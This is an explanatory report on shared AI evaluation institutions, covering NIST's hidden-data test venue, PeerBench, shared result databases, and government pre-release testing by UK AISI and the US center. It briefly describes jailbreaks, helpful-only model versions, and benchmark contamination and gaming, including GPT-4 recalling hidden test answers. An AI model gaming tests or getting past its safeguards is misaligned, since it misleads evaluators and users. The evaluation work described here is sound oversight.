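# Shared institutions for evaluating AI systems, and how deployment disclosure can set evaluation priorities

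## What shared evaluation means and why it is proposed

An artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it can cause. The companies that build the most advanced AI carry out most of these tests themselves or arrange for others to do so. Since 2023, governments, researchers and some of these companies have set up or proposed shared evaluation institutions. These are bodies or facilities through which many parties test AI systems under common rules. They include government institutes that examine a model before its release, private evaluators working under a state license, and venues that run submitted models on questions their developers have never seen.

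### Models, systems and applications

A model is the trained network, which turns an input such as a sentence into an output. A system is the product around the model, with its interface, standing instructions, filters and links to other software. An application is that product in use for a given purpose in a given setting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants. A clumsy email takes its sender a minute to fix, while a screening tool that marks down good candidates can keep them from getting a job without their ever learning why. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that only the screening may warrant independent testing.

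A developer trains a model and supplies it to others. A deployer uses a model or system in its own work or products. In the hiring example, the deployer would be the employer or a firm that sells recruitment software. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites Klarna, whose customer assistant runs on OpenAI's models, as an example of a deployer. One company can be both, and a deployer that heavily modifies a model may take on a developer's legal duties under the European Union's AI Act.

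Many tests are benchmarks, which compare models using a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule. A benchmark score usually describes the model but not how it is used. Raman and colleagues illustrate this gap with speech recognition, which makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An accuracy benchmark can detect this disparity but cannot show what happens when a court uses the software for its transcripts, where the errors enter the official record and may affect a judgment. A finding therefore holds only for a specific version, purpose, group of users and setting, which together form its evaluation boundary. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to state this boundary in every finding and to review the finding whenever the developer releases a new version.

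### The usual arrangement

Testing an advanced model takes computing power, logs and access to the model, and the developer holds most of these. As a result, Kalkar and colleagues write, developers largely decide what to test, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret it. Outside evaluators take part when a developer invites or hires them, and they often have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the private evaluator Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many outside evaluators also work with "black-box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. Deployers are in an even worse position, since they rarely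 have the information they would need from the developer to test the model in their own setting.

Most rules allow this arrangement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reviewed 136 provisions on evaluation and verification and found that 90 name self-assessment as a mechanism. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two.

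There are good reasons for developers to do much of the evaluation work. They have the expertise and the access, and Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider it cost-effective for companies to develop tests that require a lot of both. Giving outsiders access to a model also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to infer details of its design. An evaluator given a version without the usual refusals could misuse it, for instance in a cyberattack. Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, accordingly treats risk assessment as a task for internal teams, whose work outside assessments can confirm and supplement.

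Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of the security risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements. If they are right, security is a weak reason to refuse access, though developers would still need to design that access carefully.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep assessing. Hiring an outsider is therefore not enough to make an evaluation independent. An evaluator that publishes freely but runs its tests on computing credits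 about to expire would also fall short of this definition.

### Four reasons for sharing

The most familiar complaint about the usual arrangement is conflict of interest, because a developer gains from a favorable result and gains more when a regulator relies on it. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that paying an outsider can reproduce the problem, since an evaluator that depends on repeat business from developers has a motive to please them. These incentives do not establish that any particular score is false. The nearest measurements are of how fully results are reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results and found 180 combinations of model and benchmark on which both the developer and an outsider had reported. The developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the outsiders' reports gave 16.6 percent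 of them on average. Readers therefore have to take most figures on trust, especially those from developers.

Even honestly reported scores may not be comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference came from the software used to present the questions and mark the answers. The paper also gives the example of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). It is calculated as e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that models process. For the same L, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and papers may report either as "perplexity".

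Nobody knows how common such discrepancies are, because 98.2 percent of the model-and-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined had results from only one party. Among the 181 groups of scores in which several organizations had measured the same thing, 94 showed a gap of more than 5 percent. That threshold does not account for chance variation, so some of the gaps may be noise. Readers can seldom check this from the published record, since 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

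A third difficulty is contamination, the leakage of test data into training. Developers train models on text collected from the web, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers if they are on a public page. The model may later recall an answer that it was supposed to work out, which raises its score without improving its ability. A score can also mislead without any leak, when a developer knows what a benchmark rewards and steers training toward it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists contamination and the manipulation of leaderboards (public rankings of models) among the field's documented problems.

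The standard remedy is to keep some test items secret, but many benchmarks don't do this. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an earlier study of 17 benchmarks, in which 7 held back no items and another 5 held back items of an unsuitable kind. Rival developers must all trust whoever keeps the items secret, which is the argument for a common venue. Secrecy may not fully solve the problem, however. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of consumers, and compared benchmark scores with how well the models served the consumers whose needs each benchmark matched best. Hiding the test narrowed the gap between the two on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so designers of hidden tests can use it to decide what to check, but not to estimate how often the problem would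 arise.

Cost is another reason to share evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as browsing the web or writing code), spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. That paid for one run of each combination, which is weak evidence. Hugging Face reports that on one customer-service benchmark, performance can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when measured for consistency over eight runs. Running every combination eight times would cost about $320,000. A developer may pay for such tests, and then an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for overlapping ones because they don't have access to the detailed records of the earlier runs.

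Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting more expensive kinds of test. They describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good because everyone needs it but no single organization has enough reason to build it alone. Some repetition is still worth paying for, since the two LLaMA scores came to light because more than one party had run the test. Sharing saves money mainly by avoiding runs that people repeat because nobody published the details, but it would do harm if it left every user dependent on one unrepeated measurement.

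### What parties can share

These problems call for different kinds of sharing, and an institution may offer one kind without the others.

| What parties share | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test data and venue | One facility runs many developers' models on the same hidden items | Who writes the items, and whether they resemble real use |
| Access to models | A developer opens a model, and information about it, to several evaluators on common terms | How much access and time the developer allows |
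| Authority over the tests | Several parties decide together what to test, how to score it and what to publish | Who supplies the computing power and the models |
| Money | Developers or governments pay into a fund, and the fund pays evaluators | Who chooses the evaluators |
| Results | Evaluators publish scores and settings in one format | Mistakes and omissions in the original tests |

The case for sharing results is strongest where a finding about one product applies to others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes flaws that transfer between different companies' systems, including "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. An evaluator who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the other companies' customers exposed. Agreeing on methods is a more limited form of sharing. UK AISI expects that common guidance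 among government institutes will make their evaluations easier to compare, even if each institute keeps testing with its own staff and equipment.

Pooled funding would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it examines. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that leading developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first capital. No evaluator would then depend on a single client, though all would still depend on the industry unless someone outside it decided how to spend the money.

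Adan and colleagues divide authority over an evaluation into design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, control of the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. Different people often hold the two. African researchers led the design of AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, but they ran it on time-limited credits from two providers. Across the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Even so, helping to write the tests is of limited use to a participant who cannot run them.

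### Where to test, and what to test first

Two questions arise from all this. Where should the testing of AI take place, and under whose control? And what should evaluators test first?

The second question matters because no institution can test everything. Reuel and colleagues' collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but published results exist for only about 50,000 of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs, a little over 1 percent. Many of the missing pairs are not worth testing, because the model is obsolete or the benchmark does not suit it. But the count includes only models, and each model may be used in thousands of applications, each with its own evaluation boundary. A body with a few dozen staff must leave nearly all of these untested, and a time-consuming test of a minor use leaves less time to test a serious one. Without a deliberate rule for choosing, evaluators tend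 to test the most prominent systems. In Batzner and colleagues' database, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

Such a rule could be based on information about use. Deployment disclosure is information given to the public, a regulator or an evaluator about who uses an AI system, for what, how often and with what results. It can come from developers, deployers or users, in widely varying detail. It helps an evaluator estimate exposure, meaning how many people or decisions a use of AI affects in a given period. It also helps the evaluator decide what to test and how much failure to tolerate. For example, Raman and colleagues contrast a system that summarizes patient records with one that answers students' questions about their coursework.

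The criteria that Kalkar and colleagues suggest for deciding which uses need independent testing include how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people the system affects and how vulnerable they are, whether those people can contest a decision, and whether existing oversight already covers the case. An evaluator cannot settle any of these by examining the model alone. However, records of use do not reveal dangerous abilities that nobody has yet exploited, so much testing before release starts from what a model can do.

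## Common test venues with hidden data, and shared records of results

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, launched a hidden-data test venue called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the venue is meant to be a neutral host, measure the state of the art, and use data whose owners do not want to distribute it.

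### From submission to score

Participants join AITE in one of two tracks. A data provider brings a task and a dataset that outsiders cannot obtain, and learns how well leading models do the task. A developer brings a model and learns how it compares with others on the same items under the same scoring rule. NIST (2026) plans to expand AITE from three tests to hundreds in four phases. In the early phases, it will choose data providers by how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects them to have. It takes models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

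For each test, NIST publishes a specification that fixes the prompt, the form of the answer, the source of the correct answers and the scoring rule, but it keeps the items hidden. The developer signs a participation agreement and makes its model work with NIST's programming interface. NIST then runs the model on every item and scores its answers against the reference answers. It estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which measures how much the score varies across many random resamples of the items. NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organization that submitted it, so a developer cannot disclose only its good scores.

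In each of the first three tests, the model receives images and text and answers in text. One test concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons and could be used in quantum computers. The model receives part of a measurement diagram and must give the probabilities that this part shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST scores the answer by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the reference ones. An algorithm produced the reference labels, and four experts checked them independently.

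In the genome test, the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data with a list of supposed genetic variants and must determine whether the whole list is correct. The score is the average of the error rates on incorrect and correct lists. NIST drew the items from difficult regions of the genome, so the score does not measure performance on ordinary stretches of DNA.

In the public safety test, models are given three frames from a video and must judge whether they contain evidence of an emergency. The videos are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance. NIST assumes that real events make up 1 percent of cases and weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed event. An emergency service might weight missed events more heavily than false alarms, which could change how the models rank on the same answers.

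NIST scheduled testing to start in August 2026. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only a demonstration entry, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from fall 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | Items | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score for a fixed answer that ignores the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
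| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 0.01 or 1, depending on the version of the score |

The last column follows from the scoring rules. For example, a model that always answered one-third for each of the three states on the quantum dot test would score at most 0.22. The example model therefore did worse than a fixed answer on two of the three tests. An older open model's failure is weak evidence about the best current systems, but it shows that the tests leave room for improvement.

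The public safety score is harder to interpret because NIST defines two versions of it. The raw cost is 0.01 times the miss rate plus 19.8 times the false alarm rate, so a system that never raises an alarm scores 0.01. The normalized cost divides this by 0.01, which gives the same system a score of 1. The example model's posted score of 0.069 is about seven times worse than that system's if it is a raw cost, but far better if it is normalized. NIST's specification makes the normalized version the final metric, but the posted figure isn't labeled as either.

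NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified. It also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new data or tasks. The program's first three tests measure skill at technical work, not dangerous abilities, which government institutes examine in some models before release. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* nevertheless describes the program as safety analysis.

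### An earlier NIST program and its return

NIST has hosted common tests of software for decades. In 1991 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked it to build a collection of about a million documents for testing search software. According to NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations*, NIST proposed an open series of workshops around the data, which became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). NIST collected the documents and used participants' entries to help decide which ones to label. Until then, the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, offered about 750,000, with queries and judgments of which documents answered them.

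Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, estimated that from 1991 to 2009, every dollar NIST and its partners invested in the program brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The lower figure counts only the organizations that answered the survey, and the higher one extrapolates to similar organizations across the United States. Total costs were about $30 million in 2009 dollars.

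The survey asked researchers directly how much TREC was worth to them. Of the 404 people who replied, 93 worked in the United States, and nearly all of those 93 had used TREC's data. They may overvalue a service they get cheaply and want to keep. But even by the lower estimate, benefits would still have exceeded costs if respondents had overstated the benefits threefold. The benefit-to-cost ratio also leaves out the time that improved search engines saved the public.

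This is good evidence that a public body can profitably pay for test data that no single research team would build. It is weaker evidence for hidden data, because TREC distributed its collections and researchers could keep using them in their own work. AITE keeps its data hidden, so outside researchers will get scores but not the material for new experiments. Of the surveyed users of TREC's collections, 85 percent had rated such material as very important.

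### Why the same items sharpen a comparison

TREC and AITE both give competing systems the same items, which makes small differences between the systems easier to detect. If two models are tested on separate samples of questions, one may score lower only because its sample was harder. Using the same questions for both removes much of that luck from the comparison.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let X and Y be the average scores of two models on n items, and let σx and σy be the standard deviations of their scores on single items. The correlation ρ measures how far the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The variance of the difference between the averages is then

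Var(X − Y) = (σx² + σy² − 2ρσxσy) / n

With separate samples, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. The more the models tend to fail on the same items, the more a common set helps.

Suppose one model answers 70 percent of 1,000 items correctly and another answers 73 percent. When each answer is right or wrong, the variance for a single item is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so it is 0.210 for the first model and 0.197 for the second. If the models answer separate samples of items, the variance of the difference is (0.210 + 0.197)/1,000, and its square root, the standard error, is about 2.0 percentage points. The 3-point gap is only one and a half times the standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. If the models answer the same items and the correlation between their scores is ρ = 0.6, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and the gap is more than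 twice as large. Separate samples would need about 2,500 items per model to match that precision.

In this example, both models are right on about 633 of the 1,000 items and both are wrong on about 203. The stronger model alone is right on 97 of the remaining 164, and the weaker model alone is right on the other 67. Only these 164 items help show which model is better.

An evaluator needs each model's answer to each item to make this calculation. Average scores with separate margins of error are not enough. In this example, the 95 percent intervals would run from about 67 to 73 for the weaker model and from 70 to 76 for the stronger one, and a reader might wrongly call the result a tie because they overlap. AITE currently posts a separate interval for each model, but NIST, as the host, has the item-level answers and could also publish paired comparisons.

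### PeerBench: distributing the host's job

A common set of test items can still be unfair if the selection method favors some models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions whose organizers kept only items that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five models at a disadvantage against any newcomer, even one of equal ability. A private benchmark hides such choices, so everyone has to rely on its owner to write, update and score it fairly.

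Wohnig and colleagues propose an alternative called PeerBench and have put a prototype online. They compare it to a supervised exam with many examiners. The examiners, or "validators", register under a verified identity and deposit collateral that they lose if they cheat. Developers give them access to their models, and a central server checks uploads, arranges peer review and publishes the leaderboard. A round lasts about a month:

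1. Each validator writes a private set of questions and a scoring rule, then publishes a cryptographic hash of them. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing about the questions but would no longer match if the validator changed them.
2. The validator puts the questions to every model registered for that subject, publishes hashes of the answers and calculates preliminary scores.
3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions, and the validator must reveal these along with the models' answers. Other validators check them against the hashes, rerun them and investigate large mismatches.
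4. At the end of the round the validators publish everything and retire the questions for good. They rate each other's test sets for quality, and a model's final score is its average over all the sets, weighted by those ratings.
5. Validators gain or lose reputation according to the quality of their questions and how close their reviews came to the group's final verdict. Those whose reputation falls too low lose their place and their deposit.

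Only models released before the validators write the questions can take part, so their training data cannot contain the questions. This is an advantage over public benchmarks, whose questions can end up in training data. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answer options from MMLU, the knowledge test mentioned earlier, in 57 percent of cases, well above chance.

The hashes prove that a validator did not alter the questions after seeing the results, but they cannot show that the validator never passed the questions to a developer. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on validators' honesty. They expect collusion to show up when one validator's scores differ from everyone else's. This may work against a single dishonest validator, but it could also punish an honest one who tests something the others have overlooked. They leave the design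 of a scoring system that can resist collusion to future work.

Replacing questions often also makes comparisons between models less precise. If PeerBench retires every question after a month, a model tested in March and one tested in June share no questions, so the gain from pairing is lost. The proposal includes statistical adjustments to put different rounds on one scale, but rerunning the older model in the newer round is cleaner.

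### Shared records of results

Even a successful venue would run only a small share of tests, so much of the evidence will still come from developers, academics and private evaluators using their own setups. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much those setups vary. Its author earlier wrote OpenAI's account of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks.

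Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged the results over 25 trials, then went back to 5 trials for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks and usually averaged over 4 trials. Google appears to have used the full set for Gemini 3, with 10 trials and its own selection of tools. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI had one model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. It cut this to 8 for a later model, and by GPT-5 it seems to have stopped using the most common answer and added tools.

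Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging over 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score more precise but does not push it up or down, while tools, reasoning and majority votes can all raise it. The choice of tasks can also change the score. A model that solves 80 percent of OpenAI's 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 76 to 81 percent on the full 500, depending on how it does on the other 23, and companies often advertise differences smaller than that range.

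A shared record cannot make such results comparable, but it can show readers where they differ. The largest attempt is Every Eval Ever, the database that Batzner and colleagues created. It stores each evaluation run in a standard file with four main blocks of information:

- **Source:** who ran the test, and whether that was the developer or an outsider.
- **Model:** which model it was, and through which service or software the evaluator reached it.
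- **Configuration:** settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.
- **Results:** the score, its uncertainty, its range, and whether a higher or lower number is better.

An optional companion file holds the individual questions and answers. Contributors can automatically convert the output of three common testing programs, and a validator checks new files for errors. Contributors may leave fields blank, so the project can include older results that a strict standard would exclude. Once the project accepts a record, nobody can quietly overwrite it. For example, the project keeps both conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B.

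In May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports about 230,000 results by that summer. Only 2 percent of entries identify the service that ran the model, and fewer than a quarter give the temperature. Coverage is best for text-only tests of single models. When the team reran some tasks from an established leaderboard, most scores agreed with the official ones, and the records helped the team find the procedural mistakes that made the others differ.

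The companion files may be the most valuable part, because they contain the item-level answers that a paired comparison needs. OpenEval, a related project, builds its whole archive from item-level responses, with more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses. But published items can end up in the training data of future models. A hidden-data venue could avoid this by releasing whether each model got each numbered item right, but not the text of the question.

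Evaluation Cards, a project by Reuel and colleagues, present the results in Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and warnings next to the scores. The warnings cover whether the settings needed for a rerun are included, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it disagree. Researchers can open the technical details, while policymakers see a summary in plain language. The cards also trace headline figures to their exact origin. For example, the 0.994 that GPT-5 is said to score on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of one version of that benchmark, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

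The median benchmark in the collection fills only 10.7 percent of the documentation fields. Some of this gap may come from the project's own data, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description file. Developers are the only source for 15.1 percent of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks, and none of the agent results include the test plan or the limits on the agent's work. Outsiders therefore have the least information about agents, the type of system whose scores depend most on the setup.

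Inspect Evals is an open collection of ready-made benchmark programs for Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI developed. Its users all run the same prompts and scoring code, and do not have to rebuild a test from a paper's description. This removes one common cause of conflicting scores, though users can still choose different settings. It does not reduce contamination, because most of the benchmarks are public.

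### Objections to hidden-data venues

A fair criticism of a central host is that it adapts slowly. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search after the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with the size of the web. AI is changing faster than search did, and AITE has started with three tests and no fixed dates for expansion. In response to a related complaint, that secret exams slow down research, Wohnig and colleagues propose that researchers practice on open benchmarks and retired questions and use the hidden exam only to certify results. This protects the pace of research but does not help the host adopt new subjects faster. AITE's data-provider track could help with that, since outside experts can bring finished tasks. But if NIST gives much weight to ease of integration, it may favor tidy image questions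 over messy and important uses of AI.

The tasks are also narrow, as NIST acknowledges in its warning about new data. NIST says some generalization may become possible once AITE has many datasets. Until then, a good score on scripted emergency videos is only a reason to try a model on real footage. The narrowness matters less to a data provider, because it has chosen a task it cares about and wants to know which model does it best.

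Trust in the host is harder to secure, since outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes or bias. Wohnig and colleagues propose that several institutions share control of the exam, with rotating members, and that they publish statistics on its topics and difficulty and release the questions after retiring them. These measures would let outsiders find a biased test, though only after it had produced scores. A host that keeps using the same questions must also limit repeat entries. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model that gets 70 percent of 1,000 questions right. If the versions' answers correlate at 0.6, the best of the ten will gain about 1.4 points on average through luck alone. Posting all ten results, as AITE's rules require, at least lets readers see that the top score was the best of ten.

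Developers also have reason for distrust, because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are among a company's most valuable assets, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that developers keep the weights and let the evaluator query the model over the internet. The hidden questions then pass through the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Wohnig and colleagues suggest sealed software packages that protect the weights while running on the host's machines, so the questions would stay there too. The host would need enough computing power for the largest models, and the developer would have to trust the package to protect the weights. Remote access seems good enough for questions that the host will soon retire, but a venue that reuses its questions has more need of the sealed package. With either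 method, someone still has to check that the tested version is the one the company later sells.

Even with good security, a developer may see little benefit in entering a contest it could lose. The LessWrong post concedes this but points to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. The comparison works best for AI products whose buyers consider independent scores. Governments and large companies could create demand for such scores by requiring an outside evaluation before they sign a contract. AITE comes with no such requirement, so its leaderboard will cover only the developers who choose to enter.

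## Testing models before release: government institutes and invited evaluators

Unlike AITE, pre-release testing is mostly about finding dangers. Before the public can use a model, evaluators test whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon. Government institutes do some of this work, and private evaluators do some at a developer's invitation. Both kinds of evaluator need much more from the developer than a leaderboard does, and in the United States and the United Kingdom both need the developer's consent.

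### From agreement to report

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones. According to CAISI, the agreements let it test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies.

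CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It therefore had plenty of practice, but the total is less useful for judging how closely it examined each model, because the count includes tests from both before and after release and may treat a quick check the same as a study lasting weeks.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a more detailed account of such testing. It covers the institute's first year of work, which began in late 2023, so some details may have changed. The institute asks developers for both the version of a model they plan to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows harmful instructions instead of refusing them. Refusals can hide capabilities that a determined user may later find a way to reach, so testers use the helpful-only version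 to find out what the model can do. They use the release version to find out how hard it is to get the model to do it. UK AISI also wants to be able to switch the surrounding safety filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

Before the model arrives, the institute's staff write the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report, including the kinds of headline statement they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review this work early because there may be little time to check it close to release. Setting the plan in advance, or "preregistration", also makes it harder to pick a convenient measure after seeing the results. Staff choose the exact prompts only once they have access to the model, since each model responds to different ones. The developer's experts explain the model's abilities and planned safeguards and share their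 internal test results.

UK AISI then tests in tiers, so that a worrying result in a quick test leads to a slower, deeper one. It calls this scheme a pilot and a work in progress.

| Tier | What the evaluators do | When they do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many subjects | At the start | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
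| Standard | Tailored prompting, new attacks on the safeguards, some probing by experts | When light tests suggest a relevant jump in ability | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive probing by experts, sometimes studies with human participants | After a large jump or a worrying standard test | Several weeks |

In many of the automated tests, a second language model marks the answers against an expert-written guide, and UK AISI calibrates this marking against human scores. Other tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system. The institute can score these automatically and give partial credit for completing some steps, so the score indicates how close the model came even when the attack fails.

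The studies with human participants, called uplift studies, compare people using the AI with people using existing tools such as internet search. They come closest to measuring the actual concern, whether the model makes a person more dangerous than a search engine would. They are also slow and cover few subjects, so UK AISI uses lighter tests to decide what to investigate further. It does not yet know how often those tests miss something, and when one does, nobody runs the longer study.

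A model may also do badly because the evaluators have not found the right way to use it. They try different prompts, add software tools and adjust settings to improve its performance, but UK AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the tasks they later score will instead overstate the model's ability, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

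UK AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release, while there is still time to strengthen the safeguards. It has not decided how to share findings related to national security, or how much of its method to show developers. It asks companies not to log its questions, and uses code names for each company and exercise. The institute declines to certify any model as safe because it considers the science too immature.

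### The American center's name and legal footing

The US center began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new list of tasks. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports that these included voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign AI systems.

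The center has since changed its name again. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it now goes by that name and remains the industry's main contact for testing. The change fits a wider order for federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to Marine Corps guidance cited in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

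Congress has not put the center into law, so an administration can rename or redirect it without a vote. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to change this, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. In late November, Republicans still hoped that AI legislation he had co-written would pass before Democrats took control of the House on January 3, 2027. That legislation would establish the center by statute and provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

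### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

On June 2, 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route for pre-release testing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had recently shown that it could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people can. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

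1. The agencies develop a classified method for measuring a model's cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
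4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their defenses.

The order does not name the center or assign it a task, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. However, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the center plays a part in the resulting framework. The order covers only cyber abilities, which leaves biological and chemical testing to the center's separate agreements. It does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing a model.

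An earlier draft had a 90-day window. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could run the government's review alongside their other preparations and release on time. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes his view that the process should apply only to a real jump in cyber ability, not to every new version. Thirty days would be enough for UK AISI's light and standard tiers. An elevated test lasting several weeks would be hard to fit in, especially if it could begin only after the earlier tiers found something.

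The timing also affects which version gets tested. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Results from a nearly finished model are more likely to hold for the released product, but testing that late leaves less time to fix problems. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model. This would give the institute and the developer more time, but someone would have to show that the proxy was similar enough to the final model, which the institute regards as an unsolved problem.

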